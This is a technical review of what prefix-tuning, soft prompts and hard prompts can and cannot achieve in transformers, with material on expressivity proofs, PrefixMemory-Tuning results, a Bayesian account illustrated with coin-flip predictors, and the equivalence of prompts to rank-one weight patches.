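The fixed attention pattern matters again when the reply has to depend on several input tokens. Wang and colleagues proved this for a one-layer, one-head transformer using only two training examples. The inputs, $[x_1, x_0]$ and $[x_2, x_0]$, end in the same token, but the model has to give a different prescribed output at that last position for each.

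The last token's query is the same in both examples, so it divides its attention within the prompt in the same way both times. Let $b$ be the resulting average of the prompt's values. Before the MLP, the vector at the last position is

$$x_0 + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i + \alpha_i\, b \qquad \text{for } i = 1, 2.$$

Only $t_i$ and $\alpha_i$ differ between the examples. Suppose the MLP must receive $z_i$ to produce the right output. Solving for $b$ shows that $b$ must be a positive combination of $z_i - x_0$ and $-t_i$, which confines it to a wedge of directions. Wang and colleagues choose the two examples so that their wedges do not overlap, which means no single $b$ works for both, however long the prompt is.

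The theorem assumes that the query, key and value matrices have full rank, that the MLP can produce the target outputs, that attention gives different results for the two inputs, and that the MLP maps few different vectors to the same output. The last condition holds, for example, if the token vectors have at least four entries and the spectral norms of the MLP's two matrices (the largest factor by which each can stretch a vector) multiply to less than one. The theorem covers only exact outputs, not approximate ones.

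In a test with ten-dimensional tokens, Wang and colleagues built three such pairs. Adding vectors to the prompt stopped reducing the error beyond a certain length, but a rank-2 LoRA on the MLP brought the error below $10^{-10}$. LoRA succeeds because the MLP receives different vectors for the two inputs and can learn to treat them differently.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, point out that the full-rank assumption is unrealistic. In BERT-base, a value matrix has rank 64 although its tokens have 768 dimensions. They keep only the weight assumption about the MLP's norms, allow several heads, and show that most such targets cannot be reached even approximately. Their result requires the token dimension to exceed $h^2 + 2h$ for a model with $h$ heads, which BERT-base satisfies easily (768 against 168). It still applies only to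 a single layer.

Wang and colleagues also compare how many trained parameters the two methods need. For some sets of $n$ examples, a single-layer model needs at least $n$ prompt vectors, or $nd$ parameters if each vector has $d$ entries. A LoRA update can memorise $n$ examples with a number of parameters proportional to $nd$. They present this as a partial explanation for LoRA's better results in practice, but it is weak support. The prompt figure is a minimum, the LoRA figure is a maximum, and both grow at the same rate, so the comparison doesn't show whether prompts need more parameters.

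One analysis of deep models gives a condition under which different inputs can never produce identical outputs, so no prompt can fit two examples with the same answer. The condition is that every attention block and every MLP brings inputs closer together. The bound for attention loosens as the norm of the prompt vectors increases, so a prompt with a larger norm might escape the condition. In the same study, the norm of a soft prompt trained for LLaMA-7B on a textual-inference task kept rising until the loss levelled off. This fits the theory, although the norm could have grown for other reasons, such as the need to attract more attention.

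### How much a prompt can store

Meyer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to transformers of any depth. Suppose a prompt of $m_p$ vectors is supposed to make a model give $k$ arbitrary outputs, each $m$ vectors long, for $k$ given inputs. Their argument is a count. All vectors have length at most $r$ and $d$ entries, and the outputs have to be right to within $\varepsilon$. If the model's output changes at most $L$ times as much as its prompt, then prompts that are very close together give nearly the same outputs, which leaves at most about $(3Lr/\varepsilon)^{d m_p}$ prompts with distinguishable effects. There are at least $(r/3\varepsilon)^{d m k}$ distinguishable lists of outputs. Most lists are out of reach once

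$$\frac{mk}{m_p} > \frac{\log(3Lr/\varepsilon)}{\log(r/3\varepsilon)} .$$

With $r=1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L=100$, the right-hand side is about 2.9, so a prompt of 100 vectors could reliably fix at most about 290 output vectors. The amount a prompt can store grows no faster than linearly with its length, and only logarithmically with how sharply the model reacts to the prompt. The proof covers models with masking, but it assumes bounded inputs and leaves out layer normalisation.

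The limit applies to outputs that follow no pattern. A short prompt that conveys a rule, such as "translate into French", can produce the right output for any number of inputs because the model's weights already contain most of the information needed.

A second theorem sets a ceiling that holds for prompts of any length. The ceiling is too high to explain why models do worse with very long contexts, although Meyer and colleagues present it as a formal explanation. It applies only when the number of examples exceeds roughly $(2Lr)^d$. At BERT-base's 768 dimensions, that is more than $10^{231}$ examples even if $Lr = 1$. The theorem also includes the outputs at the prompt's own positions, which users never see, though Meyer and colleagues say that positional information could restrict it to the other positions.

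They are equally sceptical of the universality proofs. They calculate that a 2025 construction by Hu and colleagues would need a prompt longer than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two short input–output pairs.

### Effects in later layers

The attention pattern is guaranteed to stay fixed only at the first attention layer, where the prefix has not yet affected the input tokens. The prefix shifts that layer's outputs, so the second layer's queries and keys may be different. The shift also passes through the MLP between the two layers, where it has the same effect on a given token as a change to the MLP's weights.

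Petrov and colleagues worked out the effect on the second layer in a simplified model that feeds the output of one attention layer straight into the next. Suppose the prefix takes the same share $\alpha$ at every position. Let $H$ combine the second layer's query and key matrices, including the scaling. Leaving out terms that are the same for every $j$, which cancel in the softmax, the new score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

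$$(1-\alpha)^2\, t_i^\top H\, t_j + \alpha(1-\alpha)\, v_p^\top H\, t_j .$$

The first term is the old score, scaled down. The second is a bonus for positions whose content matches the prefix's value. Suppose the old scores for two positions were 1 and 0, giving weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If $\alpha = 0.4$ and $v_p^\top H t_j$ is 0 for the first position and 5 for the second, the new scores are 0.36 and 1.2, and the weights become 0.30 and 0.70, reversing their order. A prefix can therefore change what "tomato" attends to, as long as it acts in an earlier layer.

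Petrov and colleagues argue that this control is still limited. The bonus depends on the content of one position at a time, whereas fine-tuning can change how pairs of positions match. To test whether depth removes the limitation, they took a model with four layers and four heads that could already sort numbers and add one or two to each. They then tried to train it to replace each number with its count in the sequence. A rank-1 LoRA on the MLPs reached 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters reached 0%. Four layers is still a small model, and they leave open how far their findings apply to large pretrained models.

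### Competition between the prefix and the input

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* gives a different explanation for prefix-tuning's poor results on recent models. It accepts that prefixes can't change attention patterns in shallow transformers but argues that they do in deep ones. The direct evidence is thin, consisting of final-layer attention maps for one example from each of two datasets. In these maps, prefix-tuning visibly changed the weights among the real tokens.

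A broader test compared internal representations in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training, on a similarity scale where 1 means no change. LoRA left the similarity at 0.998, while prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 positions lowered it to 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796. Prefixes therefore change the representations a great deal, but this doesn't show that they change attention patterns, because the vectors a prefix adds would change the representations even if the patterns stayed the same. It is still plausible that prefixes change the patterns, since Petrov and colleagues' own algebra predicts such changes after the first layer.

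The proposed cause is the softmax, which splits a fixed total of attention between the prefix and the input. If every position had the same score, a prefix of 32 positions would get half the attention with an input of 32 tokens, but only about 1% with an input of 3,200. The paper's printed formula for $\alpha$ leaves the input's scores out of the denominator, which would make the prefix's share always equal to 1. The formula from Petrov and colleagues includes those scores.

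Training can raise the prefix's scores to compensate, but no single setting suits every input length. If each position in a 32-position prefix counted 100 times as much as an input token, the prefix would get half the attention when the input had 3,200 tokens and 99% when it had 32. It would have little influence on much longer inputs and would leave little attention for very short ones. Real scores vary with content, so the problem may be milder than this calculation suggests, but it should grow as models write longer chains of reasoning, as the paper also argues.

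### Moving the trained part outside the softmax

The proposed remedy, PrefixMemory-Tuning or PMT, takes the trained part out of this competition. It starts from the formula for a prefix and changes it in three steps:

1. Split the output into attention over the input and attention over the prefix, each with its own softmax, and mix the two in fixed proportions. The prefix's influence no longer depends on the length of the input.
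2. Approximate each exponentiated score in the prefix's half by a product $\phi(q)^\top \phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a simple fixed function. The prefix's keys and values then collapse into a single matrix, $\sum_k \phi(k_k)\,v_k^\top$, and a vector used for normalisation.
3. Replace that matrix with a freely trained matrix $M$, and drop the normalisation and the mixing proportions.

The result is

$$t'_i = t_i + \phi(q_i)^\top M .$$

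The model keeps the original output $t_i$ without scaling it down, and adds a trained vector that depends on the current query. The main experiments set $\phi$ to ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones to values between $-1$ and $0$.

The first experiments used one training example per class. The tasks were naming the emotion in a Reddit comment (28 classes), classifying Wikipedia abstracts (14 classes) and answering questions about dates (six possible answers). The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five trials. LoRA+ is a version of LoRA that trains its two matrices with different learning rates.

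| Task | Model | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | LoRA+ | Full fine-tuning | PMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 5.6 | 36.2 | 39.4 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| Emotions | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 21.2 | 26.8 | 32.7 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Wikipedia | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 61.3 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Wikipedia | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
| Dates | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 21.3 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
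| Dates | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.0 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

On average, PMT scored 29.4 points higher than prefix-tuning, 8.1 higher than LoRA and 3.3 higher than LoRA+. The text gives LoRA's rank as 64, but the scores match separate results for rank 32. At that rank, LoRA and PMT each train about the same number of parameters on LLaMA2, nearly 17 million.

Prefix-tuning did very badly here, scoring barely above the 17% expected from guessing on the date questions with LLaMA2. Li and Liang had found prefix-tuning at its best when data were scarce, although their smallest training sets had 50 examples rather than six. Some of the poor performance may come from training rather than from the architecture. The experiments used a constant learning rate of 0.00002, and Li and Liang found prefix-tuning very sensitive to the learning rate.

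Two further comparisons used more data but left out ordinary prefix-tuning. The first trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on human preferences, using 10,000 examples for each method. An automatic judge then compared replies on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and the model's win rate is how often the judge preferred its replies. PMT raised the win rate more than LoRA in all three kinds of training, but by 1.1 points at most. Training on example replies raised it by 0.76 points with PMT and 0.49 with LoRA. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply, raised it by 4.66 and 3.52, and SimPO, a related method, by 1.74 and 1.24.

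The second trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to criticise flawed solutions to maths problems. With 50,000 examples, PMT solved 60.0% of AMC 2023 problems, against 47.5% for LoRA, and 23.3% of AIME 2024 problems, against 16.7%. AMC has only 40 problems and AIME 30, so the gaps are five problems and two. On the larger Minerva-Math set, PMT's lead grew from 3.7 points with 4,000 examples to 38.6 points with 50,000 (62.5% against 23.9%).

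PMT is hard to describe as a prefix because it adds no positions, no keys for tokens to attend to and nothing to the key-value cache. It changes the calculation inside each attention layer, so it can't be supplied as text or cached vectors. The paper notes that another choice of $\phi$ would turn the added term into a small MLP, which is close to the adapters that Li and Liang used as a baseline. PMT's results are therefore little evidence of how well a prefix could do with better training.

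PMT leaves the attention weights over the input unchanged within each layer, so it has the same restriction that Petrov and colleagues identified in prefix-tuning. Yet it outperformed LoRA in nearly every comparison, so this restriction is unlikely to be the main reason for prefix-tuning's low scores on these tasks.

It is less certain that competition in the softmax is the main reason, because PMT both removes that competition and replaces a small set of values with a full matrix. The vectors that PMT added in the final layer varied in many more directions than those that prefix-tuning added, so the extra flexibility could account for much of the improvement. An experiment that gave an ordinary prefix its own softmax, as in the first of the three steps, would separate the two explanations.

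## Which tasks a prefix can reach

The tasks a prefix can reach depend on what the model learned in pretraining as well as on how attention works. A model trained on many kinds of text has to infer from the opening tokens which kind it is continuing. Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind analyse this as Bayesian inference in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treating the prefix as evidence about the task. They derive which tasks a prefix can and cannot reach, and test the result on networks small enough that their outputs can be compared with exact answers.

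### The prefix as evidence

A task, in this account, is a probability distribution over sequences, labelled $\tau$. Each step of pretraining draws a task at random from a distribution $P(\tau)$, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the weights to predict each token from the ones before. The model gets no label for the task. The predictor with the lowest average loss is then a weighted mixture of one predictor per task:

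$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau .$$

The first factor is the best prediction if the task is $\tau$. The second, the posterior, is the probability that the task is $\tau$ given the tokens so far. A sufficiently expressive network trained to convergence approximates this mixture. After training, its weights stay fixed and only its activations adapt to the sequence.

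A prefix $s$ adds tokens at the start. If tokens are independent once the task is fixed, as coin flips are, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\tau \mid s, x_{<n}) \propto P(\tau)\, P(s \mid \tau)\, P(x_{<n} \mid \tau).$$

A prefix multiplies each task's weight by the prefix's probability under that task. It can't add a task that was absent from pretraining or change how the model predicts within a task.

Genewein and colleagues derive a condition under which a good enough prefix exists. The target must be a single task $\tau^*$, and pretraining must have covered it:

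$$P^{\text{Target}}(\tau) = \delta(\tau = \tau^*) \quad \text{and} \quad P^{\text{Pre}}(\tau^*) > 0 .$$

Some long enough sequence of ordinary tokens then concentrates the posterior on $\tau^*$, and the model predicts almost as well as if it had been trained on that task alone. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a prefix may also reach some targets that violate it.

### Steering a coin predictor

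Suppose pretraining consists of sequences of coin flips, with a new coin for each sequence and every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the ideal predictor follows Laplace's rule:

$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

This is the share of heads among the observed flips plus one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The table shows how different hard prompts, each a sequence of flips, change the prediction.

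| Prefix | First prediction of heads | Prediction after one more head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 tails | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1 head, 5 tails | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 19 heads, 79 tails | 0.20 | 0.21 |

A prefix of three tails makes the first prediction exactly right, but if the next flip is heads, the prediction moves to 0.33. With a prefix of 98 flips, the prediction starts at the right value and stays close to it. A good prefix therefore has to narrow the posterior as well as centre it correctly.

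Genewein and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total extra log loss compared with a predictor that has the true bias built in. For Laplace's rule, the expected regret over 50 flips of this coin is about 1.5 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The best six-flip prefix, one head and five tails, reduces it to about 0.6.

The best prefix also depends on pretraining. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) considered a predictor pretrained on only two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.7. The best prefix for the 0.7 coin is all heads, because heads rule out the other coin fastest. Five heads bring the prediction to 0.699, whereas Laplace's rule would give 0.86. Without knowing the pretraining data, it would be hard to see why an all-heads prefix is the best way to get a prediction of 70% heads.

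Examples of the desired behaviour can also be a poor choice of prefix. Wenliang and colleagues pretrained networks on players of varying skill choosing between two slot machines, with eight moves at the start of each sequence to indicate the player's skill. A prefix of eight expert moves led to lower winnings than the best eight-move prefix, found by exhaustive search. The best prefix contained little exploration and mostly stayed with the better-paying machine. Expert demonstrations had to be four times as long to do equally well.

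### Mixtures and unfamiliar tasks

Now suppose each target sequence comes from one of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, chosen with equal probability. Pretraining covered both coins, but the target is no longer a single task. The ideal predictor for this mixture starts with a 0.5 probability of heads and settles on one coin within a few flips. After seven heads and three tails, the odds are 256 to 1 in favour of the 0.8 coin, and the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.80, compared with only 0.67 under Laplace's rule.

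To make the pretrained predictor behave this way, a prefix would have to produce a posterior with two peaks. Under the uniform prior, the posterior density after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is proportional to $\tau^h(1-\tau)^t$, which never has more than one peak. Its variance after $n = h + t$ flips is at most about $1/(4n)$. A prefix of mostly tails suits the first coin, and a prefix of mostly heads suits the second. A balanced prefix concentrates the posterior around 0.5, which is wrong for both coins.

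Wenliang and colleagues searched prefixes of up to 100 flips and found that the model does best on this mixture without a prefix. For coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, the best prefix is three heads and three tails, and for 0.4 and 0.6 it is eleven of each. When the two biases are close, a single peak between them approximates the mixture reasonably well, so a longer prefix helps.

The limit on which tasks a prefix can reach depends on the prior. If pretraining used only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves both equally likely. A prefix can also increase uncertainty about which coin is being flipped. If 99% of pretraining coins were fair and 1% always landed tails, seven tails in a row raise the probability of an always-tails coin from 1% to 56%. But Genewein and colleagues show that typical prefixes narrow the range of tasks, and they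 regard most of the exceptions as artificial.

The other limit concerns tasks that require behaviour unlike anything in pretraining. A coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails is one example, because Laplace's rule uses only the counts of heads and tails and so predicts about 0.5 however long the alternating prefix. A coin whose exact bias never came up in pretraining is not an example, because the uniform prior covers it. Petrov and colleagues' failure to reverse a model's sorting order with a prefix also fits this limit.

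A prefix can sometimes make a predictor imitate a new task briefly. If the predictor was pretrained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.7, a prefix of one tail and two heads brings its first predicted probability of heads to 0.61, close to a target of 0.6. As more flips arrive, the posterior settles on the 0.7 coin and the effect of the prefix disappears.

A prefix can therefore select one of several regimes, but a single prefix may be unable to keep two available so that the model can choose between them based on the input. Wenliang and colleagues suggest combining several prompted predictors, one per regime. In the coin example, two copies of the model, each with a long prefix for a different coin, would come close to the ideal predictor if each copy's weight depended on how well it had predicted the flips so far.

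Training can also remove the limit. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) trains a model on sequences whose prefix, made up of whole datasets, represents the prior. Users can then choose the prior at run time, and the model matches ideal Bayesian predictors across several families of priors. Because this model was trained to respond to prefixes, the result doesn't show that a prefix could do the same for an ordinary frozen model.

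### Experiments with two small networks

Genewein and colleagues pretrained two networks, a transformer with a single attention layer and an LSTM, on flips of coins of every bias. An LSTM is an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. They then used 50-flip sequences to adapt each network to either the single coin with bias 0.2 or the two-coin mixture, and tested it on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips. They ran each method ten times.

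They compared four kinds of prefix, each with six positions:

- a hard prompt, found by trying all 64 sequences of six flips;
- a "simplex" prefix, in which each position holds two probabilities that add up to one, such as 0.3 heads and 0.7 tails;
- a "real" prefix, in which each position holds any two numbers;
- a soft prompt, with 128 numbers at each position.

For comparison, they also trained the weights of the input embedding, the output layer, both, or the whole network. For the transformer only, they tried training a rank-4 LoRA in the attention layer.

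The soft prompt was the only kind of prefix that brought both networks to optimal performance on the single coin. Performance stayed optimal throughout the 50 flips used in tuning and worsened only slightly up to 200. Most of the weight-training methods also did very well.

On the two-coin mixture, no prefix reached the optimum. An ideal predictor built for the mixture has a regret of about 0.7 nats over 50 flips, while an ideal predictor using Laplace's rule has about 1.5. The soft prompt closed part of this gap, but lengthening it to 25 vectors made little difference. Full fine-tuning and LoRA reached the optimum, as did two of the three ways of training only the LSTM's input and output layers.

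### Soft prompts in untrained networks

Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for networks with random weights. A soft prompt brought the untrained transformer close to optimal prediction on both the two-coin mixture and coins of every bias, for which Laplace's rule is optimal. Performance dropped quickly after the 50 flips used in tuning. Soft prompts had very little effect on the untrained LSTM.

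Bayesian inference can't explain this result, because an untrained network has no learned tasks that a prefix could help it choose between. The trained vectors must instead use computations that the random weights happen to perform. Hsu and Lai's theorem about random attention layers shows that this is possible in principle.

A soft prompt can work in at least two ways. On the single coin, six trained vectors may have the same effect as a much longer run of flips, which fits the Bayesian account. The improvement on the two-coin mixture fits less well, because no run of flips does better there than no flips at all. Either the soft prompt had an effect that no evidence could have, or it corrected small errors in the pretrained network.

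For soft prompts, the mixture limit has been observed in experiments but not proven. Genewein and colleagues take it as a sign that the Bayesian account matters in practice even for soft prompts. However, the untrained transformer also fell short of the optimum on the mixture, so the cause could be the small architecture or how the prompt was trained, rather than what the network learned in pretraining.

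### What written prefixes can achieve

The Bayesian account applies most directly to hard prompts, because they consist of the same tokens as the training data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study hard prompts without assuming the model is Bayesian. In their setting, one prompt must work for a set of questions, and its success depends on the probability that a fixed transformer assigns to the correct answers.

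Deciding whether a good enough prompt of reasonable length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer, which means no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. The proof uses a transformer and a question constructed to make finding the prompt equivalent to solving a logic puzzle, so it does not imply that finding useful prompts for real models is equally hard.

Length also limits what a prompt can do. As an answer gets longer, a much shorter prompt receives a smaller share of the attention and has less effect on the average loss per token. A counting argument like Meyer and colleagues' also shows that short prompts can't produce every long answer. But the loss on each token is measured with the correct preceding tokens supplied. When a model writes freely, a short instruction can change the first few words, which then influence everything that follows.

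If the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the question loses influence instead. For any given transformer, if a prompt beyond some length produces an answer to one question, it gives that answer nearly the same probability for any other question with the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". The theorem doesn't give a practical figure for that length. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, though the proofs cover only specially constructed transformers.

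To illustrate the theory, Yu and colleagues tested four models on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, using prompts of three lengths. The short prompt was an instruction to write a strict step-by-step proof. The medium prompt was a hint condensed from the problem's solution to about a tenth of its length. The long prompt contained the hints for all 90 problems. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt.

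| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Medium | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Long | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The medium prompt's success is weak evidence about length because the prompt contained the main idea of each solution. It also changed from problem to problem, whereas the theory is about one prompt for all of them. The long prompt was the same for every problem, and it still more than doubled the smallest model's score. The models must often have found the right hint among the 90, so the question still influenced their answers at that length, although some errors came from following a hint meant for another problem.

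Yu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed for a prompt's success on a sample to carry over to new questions grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Their guarantee is very loose. For a 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it requires about 430,000 examples to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on new questions is within 10 percentage points of the rate on the sample.

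### From coins to language models

Genewein and colleagues argue that the limits should persist in large models, because better models come closer to the Bayesian ideal, which has the same limits. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) supports part of this argument. It splits a model's expected squared error into the gap between the model and the ideal predictor, which better pretraining can close, and the remaining uncertainty about the task, which only more context can reduce.

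Real language models follow the Bayesian pattern only roughly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked several open models to predict coin flips. All of them initially favoured heads. As few as three example flips improved their predictions a lot, but even after 100 flips the predictions did not fully match the coin's true bias. The models also weighted recent flips slightly more than older ones, whereas Laplace's rule weights all flips equally.

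In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions of seven models, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters, with those of Laplace's rule over 100 coin flips. Small models often changed their predictions too little, and larger ones frequently overshot towards 0 or 1.

These departures don't refute the Bayesian account. The models weren't pretrained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, and a Bayesian predictor with a different prior could favour heads, overshoot or discount old flips. Because a large model's prior is unknown, the account is hard to test on one. But Samanta and colleagues also found that the smaller models could respond differently to the same flips depending on whether they came in one message or over several turns. That is harder to explain as a difference in priors, although the context over several turns also includes the model's own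 replies.

Unlike a run of coin flips, a written prompt can also state that a coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, or that a reply should be formal for one group of users and casual for another. If the training data contain enough conditional instructions of this kind, following one may count as a single task, and the mixture limit would not apply. Genewein and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for an artificial class of predictors, in which the prefix is a short program that computes the desired mixture.

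Models differ in how well they can use such a description. When Gupta, Corona and colleagues stated the coin's bias in words, models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, largely regardless of the stated figure. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was close to 0% or 100%.

Wenliang and colleagues also tested prompts on real text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma 3 on film reviews, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many candidate prompts for positive or negative reviews, and measured which prompts best predicted real reviews. As with the coins, the best prompt did not always match its target, and sometimes differed from it in sentiment. The search rarely found the best prompt with 250 reviews, and needed about 1,700 to find it half the time.

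## How a prompt equals a change of weights

A transformer can produce exactly the same output for a given token without a prompt as with it, if its weights are changed in the right way. Researchers at Google proved this in 2025 for a broad class of models. But the required change differs from token to token, and computing it means running the model with the prompt first.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

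The theorem grew out of attempts to explain in-context learning. A prompted model behaves somewhat as if it had trained on the examples in its prompt. In 2022, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. Take a linear model that predicts $W_0 x$ for an input $x$, and $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$. One step of size $\eta$ on the squared error changes the prediction to

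$$W_0 x + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W_0 x_i)\,(x_i^\top x).$$

Each example contributes its current error, weighted by the dot product of its input with the new one. Attention without the softmax computes a sum of this form, with raw dot products as weights, if the query is $x$, the keys are the $x_i$ and the values are the errors. Suppose $W_0 = 0$, $\eta = 0.4$, and the examples map 1 to 2 and 2 to 4. For the input 3, the formula gives $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$, which is double the input, as in the examples.

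When von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on random regression problems, the weights converged to this construction or an equivalent one. The researchers expected it to explain only part of what happens in full transformers.

Dai, Sun and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022). They also removed the softmax and the scaling factor. Attention to the prompt's examples, with input vectors $x'_i$, then has the same effect on a query as adding the matrix $\sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top$ to the weights that multiply the query. This equivalence fails if the softmax is kept, because the softmax divides each attention score by a total that depends on the query.

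Dai and colleagues compared prompts of up to 32 examples with fine-tuning on the same examples, in GPT-style models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and on six classification datasets. Of the test items that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also corrected an average of 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. This overlap is weaker evidence that the two methods work alike than it seems, because prompting was often much more accurate. On one set of film-review sentences, the smaller model scored 70.5% with neither method, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with a prompt.

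### The smallest weight change with the same effect

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, avoided the simplified attention by looking at the MLP that comes after it. Consider one token in one transformer block, meaning an attention layer and its MLP. Let $a$ be the attention output at that token without the prompt and $a + \delta$ the output with it. The MLP starts by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. To get the same product without the prompt, we need a change $\Delta W$ such that

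$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + \delta), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta W\, a = W\delta .$$

Everything the MLP does after this multiplication is then identical, and so is its output.

Many matrices satisfy the equation. Dherin and colleagues choose the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. We can find it row by row. The dot product of row $k$ with $a$ has to equal the $k$-th entry of $W\delta$. Any part of the row at right angles to $a$ would make the row longer without affecting that dot product, so the shortest possible row is a multiple of $a^\top$. Stacking these rows gives

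$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2} .$$

This matrix is the token-patch. It has rank one, since all its rows are multiples of the same vector, and it is unique if $a$ is not zero. It has no effect on inputs at right angles to $a$. The same formula works when only part of the prompt is removed, where $a$ is the attention output given what remains.

The derivation makes no assumption about how attention computes $a$ and $\delta$, so it holds for softmax attention with multiple heads. Dherin and colleagues point out that it would also work with a recurrent network in place of attention.

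### Why each token needs its own patch

A two-dimensional example shows what the patch does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, $a = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (0, 1)$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The patched matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$, which is $a + \delta$, as required.

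The same patch has no effect on another token whose attention output without the prompt is $(0, 1)$, because the patched matrix returns $(0, 1)$, just as the original matrix did. If the prompt also shifts this token by $(0, 1)$, the token needs a different patch, with a single 1 in the bottom right corner, which would have no effect on the first token.

Adding the two patches together works for both tokens but may fail for others. If a third token has $a = (1, 1)$, the combined patch shifts it by $(0, 2)$, because a fixed matrix maps the sum of two vectors to the sum of their outputs. The prompt might shift this token by $(0, 1)$ again, or in another direction. In $d$ dimensions, a fixed change to $W$ can match the prompt exactly for $d$ tokens with linearly independent attention outputs. Those $d$ tokens fully determine the change, so any further token matches only by coincidence.

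Dherin and colleagues suggest that no single weight change can represent a prompt exactly in a general transformer block. In *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025), Mazzawi, Wunder and colleagues propose using a single weight change to approximate the prompt.

### The extra vector and its likeness to steering

So far the example has ignored the skip connection, which carries the attention output past the MLP and adds it to the MLP's result. If $g$ is the MLP's nonlinear step, $W'$ its second matrix, and $b$ and $b'$ its bias vectors, the block without the prompt computes

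$$a + W' g(Wa + b) + b' ,$$

leaving out normalisation. The token-patch corrects the term inside $g$, but the $a$ at the front still lacks $\delta$. Dherin and colleagues fix this by adding $\delta$ to $b'$. In the two-dimensional example, the skip connection carries $(1, 0)$ where it should carry $(1, 1)$, and adding $(0, 1)$ to the final bias makes up the difference.

Steering vectors also work by adding a vector to a block's output. Dherin and colleagues argue that steering vectors and rank-one model edits, which alter a fact stored in a model by changing one MLP matrix, are two aspects of the same mechanism. The formulas look alike, but researchers normally add the same steering vector at every position, whereas $\delta$ changes with the token and the layer and comes with a weight patch.

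A simpler way to get the same output is to add $\delta$ to the attention output before it reaches either the MLP or the skip connection. This corrects both at once without changing any weights. A change of activations and a change of weights are therefore equally exact descriptions of a prompt's effect on a token.

### Numerical checks and a comparison with fine-tuning

A model with many blocks needs a patch in each, computed in order, starting with the first. Once the patched first block gives the same output as it did with the prompt, the second block receives the correct input, and its patch follows from the same formula. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. Over 100 test problems, each block's output with the patch matched its output with the prompt to about one part in a million. Algebra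 guarantees that the two are equal, so the check mainly shows that rounding errors don't build up.

They also compared the patches with fine-tuning, on a one-layer transformer trained for the same kind of regression. For a growing number of examples, they computed the token-patch for a test input and separately fine-tuned the same MLP matrix on the same examples, one at a time. Both reduced the test error similarly, and the two weight changes pointed in similar directions.

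The falling error is weak evidence of learning through weight changes, because the patched model matches the prompted model by construction and the prompted model was trained for exactly this task. The similar directions are more interesting because nothing in the construction requires them, but they come from one small model and a problem with two input variables.

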